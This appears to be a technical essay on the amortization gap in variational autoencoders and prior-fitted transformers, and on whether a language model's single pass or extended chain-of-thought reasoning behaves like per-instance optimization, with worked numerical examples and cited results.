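1. Run the encoder to get an initial setting λ₀.
2. Take K gradient steps, each of the form λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + α × (gradient of the ELBO at λₖ), where α is the step size.
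3. Update the decoder to raise the ELBO at the refined setting λ_K.
4. Update the encoder.

Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017), in *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data*, used this method on news stories and Wikipedia articles, representing each document as a list of word counts in which most words were rare. In step 4, they trained the encoder on the ELBO of its own unrefined output. Even after long training, running up to 100 search steps per document always improved on the encoder's answer, often by a wide margin. Refinement during training produced better decoders, particularly on the larger and sparser Wikipedia data, but made little difference when the decoder was linear.

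Krishnan and colleagues improved results further in almost every case by reweighting the encoder's input so that rare words counted for more. The reweighting adds no new information about a document, so the encoder must have been failing to use words it already received.

In *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018) changed step 4 by calculating how the final ELBO depends on the encoder's weights through all K search steps. This trains the encoder to produce starting points from which the search does well. They first tested the method on artificial sequences from a known model, where the lowest possible loss was about 19.63 nats. An encoder alone reached 21.77, and a 20-step search from a random start reached 22.33. The combination reached 20.13, which removes about three-quarters of the encoder's excess loss.

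Kim and colleagues measured perplexity on questions and answers from Yahoo. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. An ordinary variational autoencoder scored 62.5, worse than the 61.6 of a language model with no hidden variable. The version of step 4 from Krishnan and colleagues scored 62.7, and the new version scored 60.4. The gain is modest for the extra computation, since every training step now requires several backward passes through the decoder. Without a limit on the size of the gradients, training also drifted toward relying too much on the search, with the encoder giving poor initial answers that the search had to fix.

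### Learning how to search

In semi-amortized inference, the encoder is learned but the search rule is ordinary gradient ascent. Marino and colleagues replaced the rule itself with a network, which they apply repeatedly:

λₜ₊₁ = f(gradient of the ELBO at λₜ, λₜ)

The network still amortizes, because its weights are shared across all inputs, but it learns how to improve an answer. An ordinary encoder is close to the special case of a single step. If every search begins from the same q, the first error signal is a rescaled copy of the input, so the network effectively receives the input itself. Later steps differ because the error then depends on how well the current answer explains the input.

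After training with 16 steps, the learned rule converged faster and reached better answers than standard optimizers on held-out digits, and it remained stable when run for hundreds of steps. The negative log-likelihood fell from 84.14 to 83.84 nats on MNIST, and from 5.823 to 5.64 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. On a set of news stories, perplexity fell from 323 to 285. The improvement on digits is slight, and the much larger one on text fits what Krishnan and colleagues found for sparse data.

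Network size alone does not explain the gain. One version received only gradients, so its input layer was smaller than an ordinary encoder's, yet it still performed better. However, it also received repeated feedback from the decoder, which requires extra computation for every input.

A single pass through a better-designed network can sometimes beat a single pass followed by a search. *Recursive Inference for Variational Autoencoders* (2020) builds up a mixture of encoders whose combined output takes one forward pass to compute. It reports higher test likelihood on several benchmarks than semi-amortized methods, which run a search after the first pass.

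### Training on solved cases

Another approach does the extra computation before any new input arrives, by training the encoder on examples with good answers. Those answers can come from a search. Kim and colleagues tested this by training the encoder to bring its first output close to the refined one, then searching from that first output as before. On the Yahoo data, where lower scores are better, this scored 62.3, barely improving on the ordinary model's 62.5. At least in that experiment, training the encoder to copy the search results helped less than training through the search.

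The decoder can also supply solved cases, since it runs from hidden causes to observations. If we draw an illness from the prior and have the decoder generate symptoms, we know which illness produced them. We can generate unlimited cases this way, which is useful when an encoder has overfitted a limited set of real ones. The classic "wake-sleep" algorithm trains its encoder this way. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method by training on a mixture of real and generated images, with the ELBO in place of wake-sleep's encoder objective. They kept the real images because even a well-trained decoder's images differ slightly from real ones, and training on generated images alone gave worse results.

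In their compression tests, this training reduced file sizes by as much as the seven or eight search steps per image did, without adding compression time. Better training can therefore completely replace a short search when an encoder performs poorly on new inputs. It cannot help an encoder that lacks the relevant information. A search can help such an encoder only if the missing information is available when the search runs, and in a live system future observations are not.

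### The case for a weaker encoder

These remedies are all meant to bring the encoder's output closer to λₙ* on every training input. *Amortized Inference Regularization* argues that this can be the wrong goal when data are limited, because an encoder that matches λₙ* on every training input may swing wildly between them. The paper proposes adding random noise to the encoder's input during training, which pushes it to give similar answers to similar inputs. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best encoder then outputs a weighted average of the right answers for nearby training cases. Another version of the method caps the size of the encoder's weights.

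On MNIST test images, adding noise improved the negative log-likelihood from 86.93 to 86.46 nats and cut the total inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34. A larger encoder without this restriction did worse than the original on both measures, at 87.43 and 11.32. Across three small datasets, a well-chosen amount of restriction improved the log-likelihood by 0.5 to 1.0 nats, but too much made it worse. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the log-likelihood improved by one nat even though the inference gap did not shrink. A smoother encoder also leads to a smoother decoder, which seems to be a benefit in itself.

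### A quick test, and what it misses

Margossian and Blei suggest an informal check for a gap. It takes little compute, requiring only a few steps of per-instance optimization from the trained encoder's output to see whether the ELBO rises. If it does, the encoder may not be expressive enough.

A positive result could have more than one cause. They note that the encoder's training may have settled in a local optimum, which optimizing λ directly can escape. An encoder that lacks a needed input would also fail the test, as the one that received only xₙ in the saw series presumably would. Distinguishing these causes requires further experiments, such as retraining from new random starts, enlarging the network or supplying more of the input.

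A test can also fail to detect a real gap. In a difficult, high-dimensional problem, a search may need many steps before the score improves at all, so a short search would miss the gap. A test that uses only training inputs will miss a failure to generalize.

The test can also show almost no gap because the model has adapted to its encoder. Like the house-number model that barely used z, the ordinary model that Kim and colleagues trained on Yahoo text made almost no use of its hidden variable. When they discarded its encoder and ran 40 search steps from a random start, perplexity improved only from 62.7 to 62.3, still well above the 60.4 they got by refining during training.

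## What would count as the amortization gap of a language model's forward pass?

Calculating an amortization gap requires an input, a target distribution for that input, a family of permitted outputs, the best member of that family, and one function shared by all inputs. A variational autoencoder has all five. An ordinary language model clearly has the input and the shared function, but researchers have to choose its target, and the size of the gap depends on that choice.

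Some transformers avoid this difficulty because their designers know the exact target. In these networks, a forward pass has an amortization gap in the literal sense, and it can be measured.

### Transformers with an exact target

Suppose a mint makes coins with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely, and one coin lands heads three times and tails once. The exact Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. A network that reads the four tosses and outputs 0.6 is off by 0.009 nats.

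Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks, or prior-fitted networks for short, which learn to make predictions of this kind. The designer writes a program that generates random tasks, and this program serves as the prior. Each training step draws a task, draws a dataset from it and hides one label. The network reads the rest of the data and outputs a distribution for the hidden label in one forward pass. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. The tasks keep changing, so the network has to learn to infer from the data in front of it. Müller and colleagues prove that

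average loss = average KL(exact prediction ‖ network's output) + a constant

The constant does not depend on the network, so lowering the loss lowers the average divergence from the exact prediction. This divergence is the reverse of the one in variational inference because it averages over the exact prediction instead of the network's output. It therefore heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something that often happens.

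The measured errors can be tiny. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on problems with known answers. In one problem, a secret one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols was revealed a pair at a time, and the network's predictions for new symbols were 0.0008 nats from exact. The error was 0.0001 nats in a hidden Markov model and 0.034 nats in a linear regression. For the hidden Markov model, the network's error in entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, rose from 0.000075 bits at 20 steps, the length it was trained on, to 0.029 bits at 50 steps. A second transformer of almost the same size, used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits even at the trained length, so a measured gap applies only to the network it was measured on, as it does with encoders.

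Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested whether transformers also learn the prior. They trained one transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with every bias equally likely. On new coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For the two exact Bayesian predictors, the difference is 2.290 bits.

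Other comparisons use a slow method as the reference. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) reports that a transformer's posterior samples were very similar to those from a standard sampling algorithm. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) compares one-pass networks with a separate optimization for each dataset. When estimating the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian, a network that pools the data points had a squared-error loss of 2.22, about 10% higher than the 2.02 for optimization. In 100 dimensions, the network's loss was 129.7, about 29% higher than the 100.9 for optimization.

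The most realistic test is in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026). It used generated tables with the mixed and correlated columns typical of real data, and labels drawn from random neural networks. The reference for each task combined 24 long runs of a sampling algorithm. The transformer tracked the reference closely on average, but its errors were concentrated in a small share of inputs. With 64 data points to learn from, a tenth of the inputs accounted for 60–66% of the total divergence, and with 1,024 or more, for over 80%. At 4,096 points, the transformer's prediction fell outside the range of all 24 runs for more than a third of inputs. Its probabilities were still well calibrated overall, so a calibration check would not have revealed the gap.

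### Losses that an exact predictor shares

Much of a network's loss may have nothing to do with amortization. Hülskamp and colleagues distinguish two other sources of loss, context error and prior error. Context error comes from limited data. For example, after seeing three heads and one tail, even an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads, though the coin's true chance may be 0.9. Prior error arises when real tasks differ from those the prior generates.

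Feder and Urbanke report a case of prior error. They trained a transformer on sequences drawn from 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of independently changing values, and tested it on sequences with the symbols shuffled. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was 2.309 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the true source. For the exact Bayesian predictor with the same training prior, the difference was 2.299 bits. The amortization gap could therefore account for only about 0.01 bits per token, and training the network to imitate its target more closely would hardly have helped.

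Even in these designed settings, a researcher can measure the gap against the wrong target. Suppose half of all datasets have 20% positive labels and mostly low measurements, and the other half have 80% positive labels and mostly high measurements. The task is to predict the label of an item with a high measurement before seeing any labels. Such a measurement is nine times as likely in the second kind of dataset. Using it as a clue to the kind of dataset gives a probability of 0.74 for a positive label, and ignoring it gives 0.5. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard training targets the prediction that uses the clue, although earlier work had assumed that it targets the prediction that ignores it. The network trained in that paper did use such clues. If a network outputs 0.74, comparing that output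 with 0.5 gives a gap of 0.13 nats, although the true gap is zero.

### Matching the parts

| Part | Variational autoencoder | Prior-fitted network | Ordinary language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | An image or document | A dataset and a query | The prompt |
| Shared function | The encoder | The trained transformer | The trained transformer |
| Permitted outputs | Often only Gaussians | Any distribution over the labels | Any distribution over yes and no |
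| Target | The posterior under the prior and decoder | The exact prediction under the prior | Researchers must choose |
| Best output for this input | The family member with the highest ELBO | The target itself | The target itself, once chosen |

The single pass and the reference have to receive the same information. If the model looks something up while reasoning, the reference uses information the single pass lacked, so part of the difference between them is a conditioning gap.

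The shared function is the network with its trained weights. The comparison is simplest for one-word answers such as yes or no, because longer answers usually take several passes.

With two possible answers, the network can match any target distribution as closely as we like. The approximation gap is therefore zero, as in the clinic example, and the whole shortfall is amortization gap. With the full vocabulary, the approximation gap may not be zero, because the network computes all its output probabilities from a list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary, which puts some distributions out of reach.

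That leaves the target. There are four plausible candidates, and they can disagree badly.

### The average over reasoning traces

A natural choice is the answer that the same model gives after extended reasoning. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) treats the written reasoning r as a hidden variable between the question x and the answer y. The probability of an answer is then

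P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(y | x, r), summed over every possible reasoning text r

Nobody can list every reasoning text a model might write, but sampling 100 of them and counting the answers gives an estimate of the average over all of them. If the model's probabilities were consistent, the full average would equal the probability the model gives an answer when it responds directly. They need not be consistent, because a request to answer at once and a request to reason first are different contexts, and nothing in the network's design makes the two results agree. The gap between the direct probability and the average measures this inconsistency.

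Suppose a model has to say whether 1,003 is a prime number. In a single pass it gives yes a probability of 0.6, and 90 of 100 sampled traces end in yes. Then

KL(single pass ‖ trace average) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31 nats

The entire 0.31 nats is amortization gap, because the network could have output 0.9. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives 0.23 nats, so anyone reporting the gap should state the direction.

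The trace average depends on how the model is prompted to reason. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes an arithmetic problem on which a model gave the correct answer 60% of the time with ordinary chain of thought, and each of two wrong answers 20% of the time. With another prompting strategy, the figures were 64%, 35% and 1%. The accuracy is almost the same, but the divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.45 nats, which is more than the gap in the prime-number example.

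The reasoning may also determine the top answer without determining the other probabilities. In an experiment from *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), models used one another's reasoning to answer questions about sentence pairs whose logical relation human readers had labeled. The choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 8.7% of the variation in how far the models' probabilities were from the distribution of human answers. The identity of the answering model explained 83.3% of that second variation. A KL divergence depends on every probability, so part of a measured gap may reflect how a model tends to spread probability over the alternatives.

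Finally, reasoning can make a model's output worse. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, on a task where the model gathers information by asking questions, switching on reasoning in the base model lowered its success rate in every category. Using the trace average as the target assumes that reasoning reaches the best available output, which has to be tested empirically.

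### The verified correct answer

The number 1,003 is 17 × 59, so it is not prime. A trace that stops after testing 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 as divisors will wrongly label it prime.

If the target is the correct answer, it gives "no" a probability of 1. The divergence from the single pass to this target is infinite, because the single pass gives 0.6 to "yes", which has zero probability under the target. The divergence in the other direction is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is 0.92 nats for the single pass and 2.30 for the trace average. Training the single pass to output 0.9 for "yes" would remove the 0.31-nat gap against the trace average but increase the loss against the correct answer by 1.39 nats.

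On a single question, moving from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the loss if the correct answer is no. Over many questions with these probabilities, the move reduces the average loss if the correct answer is yes more than 77% of the time. If it is yes 90% of the time, matching the trace average, the average reduction is 0.23 nats. So the trace average is a useful target to the extent that its probabilities are well calibrated.

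The verified answer is the easiest of the four targets to defend, and most benchmarks use it. But the loss measured against it includes every kind of failure. A model that assigns probability 0.4 to the right birthplace of an obscure poet may never have read where the poet was born. No amount of computation on that question would supply the fact, so it would be wrong to call the loss an amortization gap. The verified answer is also too strict a target for questions with inherent uncertainty. The right prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, but scoring it against a verified outcome of heads would make it look like a mistake.

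### The ideal Bayesian prediction from the training data

The candidate target closest to the exact targets of prior-fitted networks is the prediction a perfect statistician would make after reading all the training text, with unlimited time to calculate. The gap measured against it includes losses from calculations the network fails to do, but not losses from missing facts, since the statistician would lack them too.

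The training text alone does not determine this prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) compares a transformer with two reference posteriors, memorizing and generalizing. In the coin example, suppose that every coin in training had a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. After ten heads in a row, a memorizing statistician, who expects one of those coins again, predicts heads with probability 0.80. A generalizing statistician, who treats the training coins as samples from a mint that makes every bias equally likely, predicts 0.92. A network that outputs 0.92 therefore has a gap only by the memorizing standard. Hülskamp and colleagues describe earlier regression experiments in which transformers trained on few tasks matched the memorizing standard and those trained on many matched the generalizing one, so neither standard is right for every network.

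The amortization gap is harder to measure for ordinary text. Agarwal and colleagues note that natural language has no known posterior to check predictions against. Feder and Urbanke add that if the training texts are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, the network has no exact Bayesian predictor to imitate.

Researchers can still test for departures from Bayesian behavior. For example, a Bayesian forecast for a coin does not depend on the order of the tosses, while a transformer's forecast may. But *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that order effects only rule out an exact match. A network with order effects can still have an average loss close to that of an exact Bayesian, so detecting them doesn't measure the size of the gap.

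The statistician predicts what the text will say, whether or not it is true. If people often mistakenly write that 1,003 is prime, the ideal prediction gives that claim a high probability, and a network that repeats the error has no gap.

### What follows from the stored facts

The last candidate is what the model could deduce from facts it has already learned. Suppose it can correctly name a book's author and say where that author was born. Asking where the book's author was born is a two-hop question, because the model must combine two facts about a person the question doesn't name. If the single pass gets it wrong, the model still had both facts it needed. This target captures the original intuition better than the other three.

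It is awkward to turn into a distribution, though. If the model gives each of the two facts a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is at least 0.8, but the exact value depends on how the facts are related. Researchers also have to find out which facts are stored by prompting the model, and its answers may change with the wording of the prompt. Contradictory stored facts are also a problem, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

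Deduction also has no natural stopping point. Elementary arithmetic implies that 1,003 is composite, but it also implies theorems whose proofs are hundreds of pages long. Counting every unproved consequence would make the gap too large to be informative, so a usable definition needs a limit on the number of deductive steps. Whether a model knows a conclusion it could deduce but does not state is a separate question.

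### A broad and a narrow reading

Even with an agreed target, the claim that single passes fail because of an amortization gap can mean two things. In the broad sense, the gap includes any loss from using one fixed function instead of a separate computation for each input. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) applied the term to vision in roughly this way, comparing a single pass through a network with the best solution that repeated processing might find. The objective also doesn't have to be the ELBO. Amos (2023), in *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*, covers uses of amortization in control, reinforcement learning and other fields.

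The broad reading of the amortization gap includes error from limited depth. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) proves by construction that a transformer's layers can carry out gradient descent toward an exact Bayesian prediction, with an error bound that depends on the number of layers. This supports a commenter on Millidge's post *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* who doubted that direct optimization needs recurrence. A forward pass can contain a short search, but the number of layers limits its length, even in a perfectly trained network.

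For yes/no questions, the broad reading is close to true by definition. The network can output any probability, so any shortfall against the target counts as amortization gap. Saying that amortization causes the shortfall therefore doesn't explain it.

The narrow reading makes a claim that could be false. It says that a network of the same depth could have given the right answers, but its training included too few inputs that call for the same kind of inference, or its weights served other inputs at the expense of these. One has to apply it to a class of questions, since training can make almost any network give the right answer to one particular question. For a class such as two-hop questions, and with the target fixed, the average loss splits into three:

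1. the loss that remains with the best weights for that class alone, at the network's actual size and depth
2. the extra loss from using the weights that are best for the whole training mixture
3. the extra loss from finite data and imperfect training

The broad reading includes all three. The narrow reading excludes the loss in line 1 and any part of line 3 caused by a poor optimizer rather than a lack of suitable examples. Researchers can test whether a lack of examples causes the gap by keeping the architecture fixed and varying how much of the training data requires that kind of inference. If adding much more of this data barely changes the gap, depth or size is the more likely cause.

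Feder and Urbanke's results suggest that the number of layers and the amount of training both matter. When the pairing of symbols with values was the same in every sequence, going from two layers to four reduced the largest gap from 0.124 bits to between 0.044 and 0.049. Both networks trained on the same number of sequences, so more data cannot explain the improvement. When the pairing changed from one sequence to the next, two-layer networks lost about 0.14 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, almost four times the 0.038 lost by the exact Bayesian. Eight-layer networks lost only 0.040, but they also had more training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of training.

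Hülskamp and colleagues provide some evidence for the narrow reading. They gave a trained network inputs 1.5 to 3 times as far from zero as typical training inputs, without changing the rule that determined the exact prediction. With 64 or more data points, the gap grew steadily as the inputs moved farther from zero. Larger inputs might also be harder in themselves, so this is only suggestive. Another comparison gave a mixed result. A network trained on fewer large tables had about twice the relative error at 4,096 data points, as expected, but its relative error was also higher at 64 points, a size it had trained on more.

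### No separate generative model

All these choices arise from one difference between a language model and an autoencoder. An autoencoder's decoder and prior determine the true posterior for every input, whatever the encoder outputs, so Cremer and colleagues could compare several encoders for one decoder. *Amortized Inference Regularization* likewise defines the best encoder and the best answer for each input relative to a fixed generative model. A language model has no second network, so only the weights that produce the answer could determine what the answer should have been.

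One reply is that a language model is itself a generative model, since it assigns a probability to any text. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* uses a fixed language model to define a posterior over reasoning texts, given a question and its answer. Computing this posterior exactly would take too much computation, so the paper trains a model to sample from it. This sampler has an amortization gap in the strict sense. But the posterior is over reasoning that leads to a given answer, so it does not determine which answer is correct.

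If the target is the model's own reasoning, it moves during training, because training the single pass to match the trace average also changes the weights that produce the traces. Autoencoders have a similar problem, since the decoder adapts to the encoder. Using a frozen copy of the original model keeps the target fixed, but the frozen copy's conclusions may be wrong. In the prime-number example, a single pass trained to match those conclusions exactly would give "yes" a probability of 0.9.

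## Does extended reasoning behave like per-instance optimization?

Using a model's reasoned answer as the target makes sense only if reasoning comes close to the best available answer, as the search for q* does in a variational autoencoder. That search has four features to look for in a language model:

1. It has a fixed objective. The ELBO scores any candidate q for an input, and the scoring rule stays the same throughout the search.
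2. More steps bring improvement. With a suitable step size, gradient steps raise the ELBO, apart from noise in estimating it.
3. It converges. After enough steps the score stops rising, and running the search for longer changes little.
4. It often starts from the amortized guess. Semi-amortized methods begin at the encoder's output, although a search can begin anywhere.

The objective matters most, since without one it is unclear what would count as an improvement.

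### Go with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, is a clear positive case. In one pass, its neural network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The program can play from this output alone by always choosing the most probable move.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the full program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It uses the same network to guide a tree search made up of many simulations. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position, choosing each move by adding a bonus to the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through it and taking the move with the highest total. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network assigns a higher probability, and it shrinks each time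 the search tries the move. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program runs the network there and adds the estimated value to the averages of the moves that led to it. After many simulations, the program favors the move it has tried most often. The network's initial probabilities therefore guide the search at first and have less influence as results accumulate.

Silver and colleagues rated both versions on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning 75% of games. The raw network scored 3,055, close to the 3,144 scored by the program that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, it scored 5,185. If the scale held over a gap that wide, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

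Both versions had the same weights and saw the same board, so missing facts cannot explain the difference. The gap also remained after training pushed the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. The objective depends partly on the network, because the search usually stops before the end of the game and relies on the network's own value estimates. But the rules of Go determine which position follows each move and who has won at the end.

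### Is a chain of thought a search?

Millidge counts chain of thought as a basic form of direct optimization and argues that an optimizer could in principle form across many linked passes, even if a single pass can't contain one.

One objection to treating extended reasoning as per-instance optimization is that every token in the chain comes from another forward pass, which is itself an amortized guess. No procedure scores the reasoning so far or discards steps that lower the score. If the model writes "wait" and returns to an earlier step, that choice is also an amortized guess.

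The first half of this objection is too broad, because a series of amortized steps can be an optimizer. The learned search rule of Marino and colleagues consists of such steps, and it is still per-instance optimization because each step receives the gradient of the ELBO for the input in question.

The objection that extended reasoning has no objective is harder to answer. A developer can supply one by sampling many traces and keeping the answer that a separate scoring model rates highest, but that score doesn't guide the reasoning within each trace. Reinforcement learning does give reasoning models an objective during training by rewarding correct final answers, but this objective is summed over many questions, as the ELBO is summed over many examples to train an encoder. Training therefore produces a general way of reasoning that may suit some questions badly. By this argument, extended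 reasoning is itself partly amortized.

### The trace as a hidden variable

Another line of work does give reasoning an ELBO. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the written reasoning as a latent variable z and use the trace average, p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z), as a training objective. The aim is to find weights that make the known right answer y probable under that average. Since nobody can compute the full sum, variational methods use a lower bound that holds for any distribution q over traces:

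log p(y | x) ≥ (average under q of log p(y | x, z)) − KL(q ‖ p(z | x))

The first term favors traces that lead to the right answer, and the second penalizes traces the model would be unlikely to write. *RationalRewards* (2026) applies the bound to written explanations of preferences and notes that the shortfall is exactly KL(q ‖ p(z | x, y)), the divergence of q from the posterior over traces given both question and answer.

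Suppose a model writes a careful trace 20% of the time and a hasty one 80% of the time. Careful traces always give the right answer, and hasty ones give it a quarter of the time. The right answer then has probability 0.4, and its logarithm is −0.916. Half of the traces that reach the right answer are careful, so the posterior is split 50/50 between careful and hasty traces. If q keeps the model's 20/80 split, the lower bound on the logarithm is −1.109, which is 0.193 nats too low. Changing q to 50/50 removes the shortfall.

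Phan and colleagues approximate this posterior without an encoder. Their method stores one trace for each training question, often written with the answer as a hint. It then samples a new trace from the model without the hint and replaces the stored one if the new trace reaches the right answer. The model is trained on the stored traces that are correct. In the example, the method would replace the stored trace once in every 2.5 attempts on average. On school arithmetic problems and a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it outperformed several alternatives, including training on human-written reasoning.

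Other methods train an encoder to produce the traces. *RAVR* (2025) uses what it calls an amortized posterior, which receives the question and the reference answer. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), the encoder receives a hint, such as a rephrased version of the answer. *RationalRewards* uses a teacher model that is shown the preferred result to write explanations, then trains a student to write them without seeing it.

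These encoders map a question and its answer to reasoning, whereas a single pass maps a question to an answer. The two amortizations have separate gaps, and one can be zero while the other is large. In the example, an encoder that outputs exactly 50/50 has no amortization gap, whatever answer the model produces in a single pass.

An encoder that needs the answer also can't be used on a new question, whose answer is unknown. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) calls this a fundamental mismatch between training and inference. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* avoids the mismatch on reasoning tasks by giving its sampler only the question, which makes the sampler an ordinary language model that writes reasoning. *ReGuLaR* (2026) also leaves out the answer. Its encoder turns the question into a short series of hidden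 states, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the written reasoning from them.

Computing log p(y | x, z) for the right answer requires knowing that answer, so the bound does not supply the objective that ordinary chain of thought lacks. On a new question, the model draws a trace from p(z | x) without searching for a better one. Phan and colleagues point out that a majority vote over many traces converges to the most likely answer under the trace average. That answer can be wrong, and in the example, if the 60% of traces that fail all give the same wrong answer, drawing more traces makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

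One recent method optimizes separately for each question without knowing the answer. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) alternates between writing a trace and adjusting a "latent thought vector", a set of numbers that guides the trace. The paper shows that this raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the question, so the method fully meets the requirement of a fixed objective. However, the objective rewards a trace and a vector that fit each other, so a trace that is coherent but wrong could still score well.

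### When the answer settles

Researchers can check ordinary reasoning traces for improvement and convergence even without an objective. They cut a finished trace partway through, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and make the model answer from what remains. They repeat this at many points to record how the answer changes over the trace.

On average, models answer more accurately when given more of their reasoning trace. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five open models at every tenth of their length. On GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions), accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, and it rose fastest over the last 40% of the trace. Replacing the trace with random tokens of the same length left accuracy within about four points of the starting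 level, and a trace from a different question helped little or lowered accuracy. The benefit therefore comes mostly from the trace's content, not from the extra passes alone.

Sound reasoning can improve a model's answers on average and still make its best guess worse at some steps. Suppose a model must decide whether 1,003 is prime. About one in seven numbers of that size is prime, so "no" is a good first guess. After the model rules out every prime divisor up to 13, the chance that the number is prime rises to about three-quarters. The next test shows that 17 divides it. A model forced to answer just before that test should say "yes", although every step so far was correct and useful. The model can settle the answer only when a calculation finishes, which looks more like running a procedure than gradually refining a guess. This fits Kurtulush's explanation, that some problems need more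 sequential steps than one pass can hold, at least as well as it fits optimization.

Many traces reach a stable answer, often well before they end. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and found that 54% of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning tokens on a set of hard problems came after the answer had stopped changing. On a broader set of problems, the figure was 64%. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forced an answer after every sentence and found that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries. In the rest, the model gave the same answer with no reasoning at all. The 32% is an average that includes tasks such as choosing a software tool, where the answer hardly ever changed, so it would be higher for mathematics or multiple-choice questions alone.

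How early the answer settles varies a lot by task. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) found that answers to factual questions from Natural Questions typically settled almost immediately. Answers settled about 80% of the way through the reasoning on GSM8K and the competition-style problems of MATH-500, and about 90% of the way through on GPQA and a mathematics olympiad qualifier. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) reports a much earlier point for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. In 88% of traces, a correct answer appeared early and persisted at every later check, settling a median of 21% of the way through the trace. These percentages are a poor way to compare models, because a model that spends longer checking its work will seem to settle earlier even if it took just as long to find the answer.

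A stable answer is also weaker evidence than convergence in optimization. Brown and colleagues count an answer as stable if it stops changing, even if it is wrong. In one of their traces, the forced answer reached the correct 107 degrees, changed to 106 and later returned to 107. Datta and colleagues found about three such brief flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions.

Extended reasoning also has no reliable sign that it has finished. Cremer and colleagues could stop each search when the ELBO stopped rising. When Lorup simulated stopping Qwen3.5-9B after three consecutive forced answers agreed, accuracy fell by as much as 9.2 percentage points. Of 1,276 hard problems, 213 had hit the limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens, and letting the model continue to 80,000 on those gained 32 correct answers.

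Forcing an answer can produce a wrong one even when the model would have reached the right one by continuing to reason. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared forced answers with free continuations, in which the model carries on reasoning from the cut. When the trace was cut after its first tenth, Qwen3-32B's free continuations were usually right on 70% of MATH-500 problems, but its forced answers were right on only 34%. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the model gave 50 when forced, but gave the correct answer, −50, in all eight free continuations.

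A correct free continuation from an early cut may show only that the model can solve the problem, since it can work out the whole problem after the cut and its ordinary accuracy on the set was 82%. The experiment therefore does not establish Wang and Zhu's conclusion that the model has the answer before it can state it. Forced answers may lag behind what the model has worked out, and free continuations include work done after the cut, so neither shows exactly when the model reaches an answer.

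### When more reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest task, the prompt says you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer to every question in the set is 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of them right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distracting statements.

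Claude Opus 4's result is stronger evidence than R1's that extra reasoning lowers accuracy. R1's accuracy fell with length when Gema and colleagues sampled five responses to each question and compared the shorter with the longer ones, but the longer responses might have resulted from confusion rather than caused it. R1's accuracy did not fall when they varied the length by asking for more or less reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell under both methods.

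Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding examples of students with known grades to the prompt largely corrected this, perhaps because the model could then check its reasoning against them.

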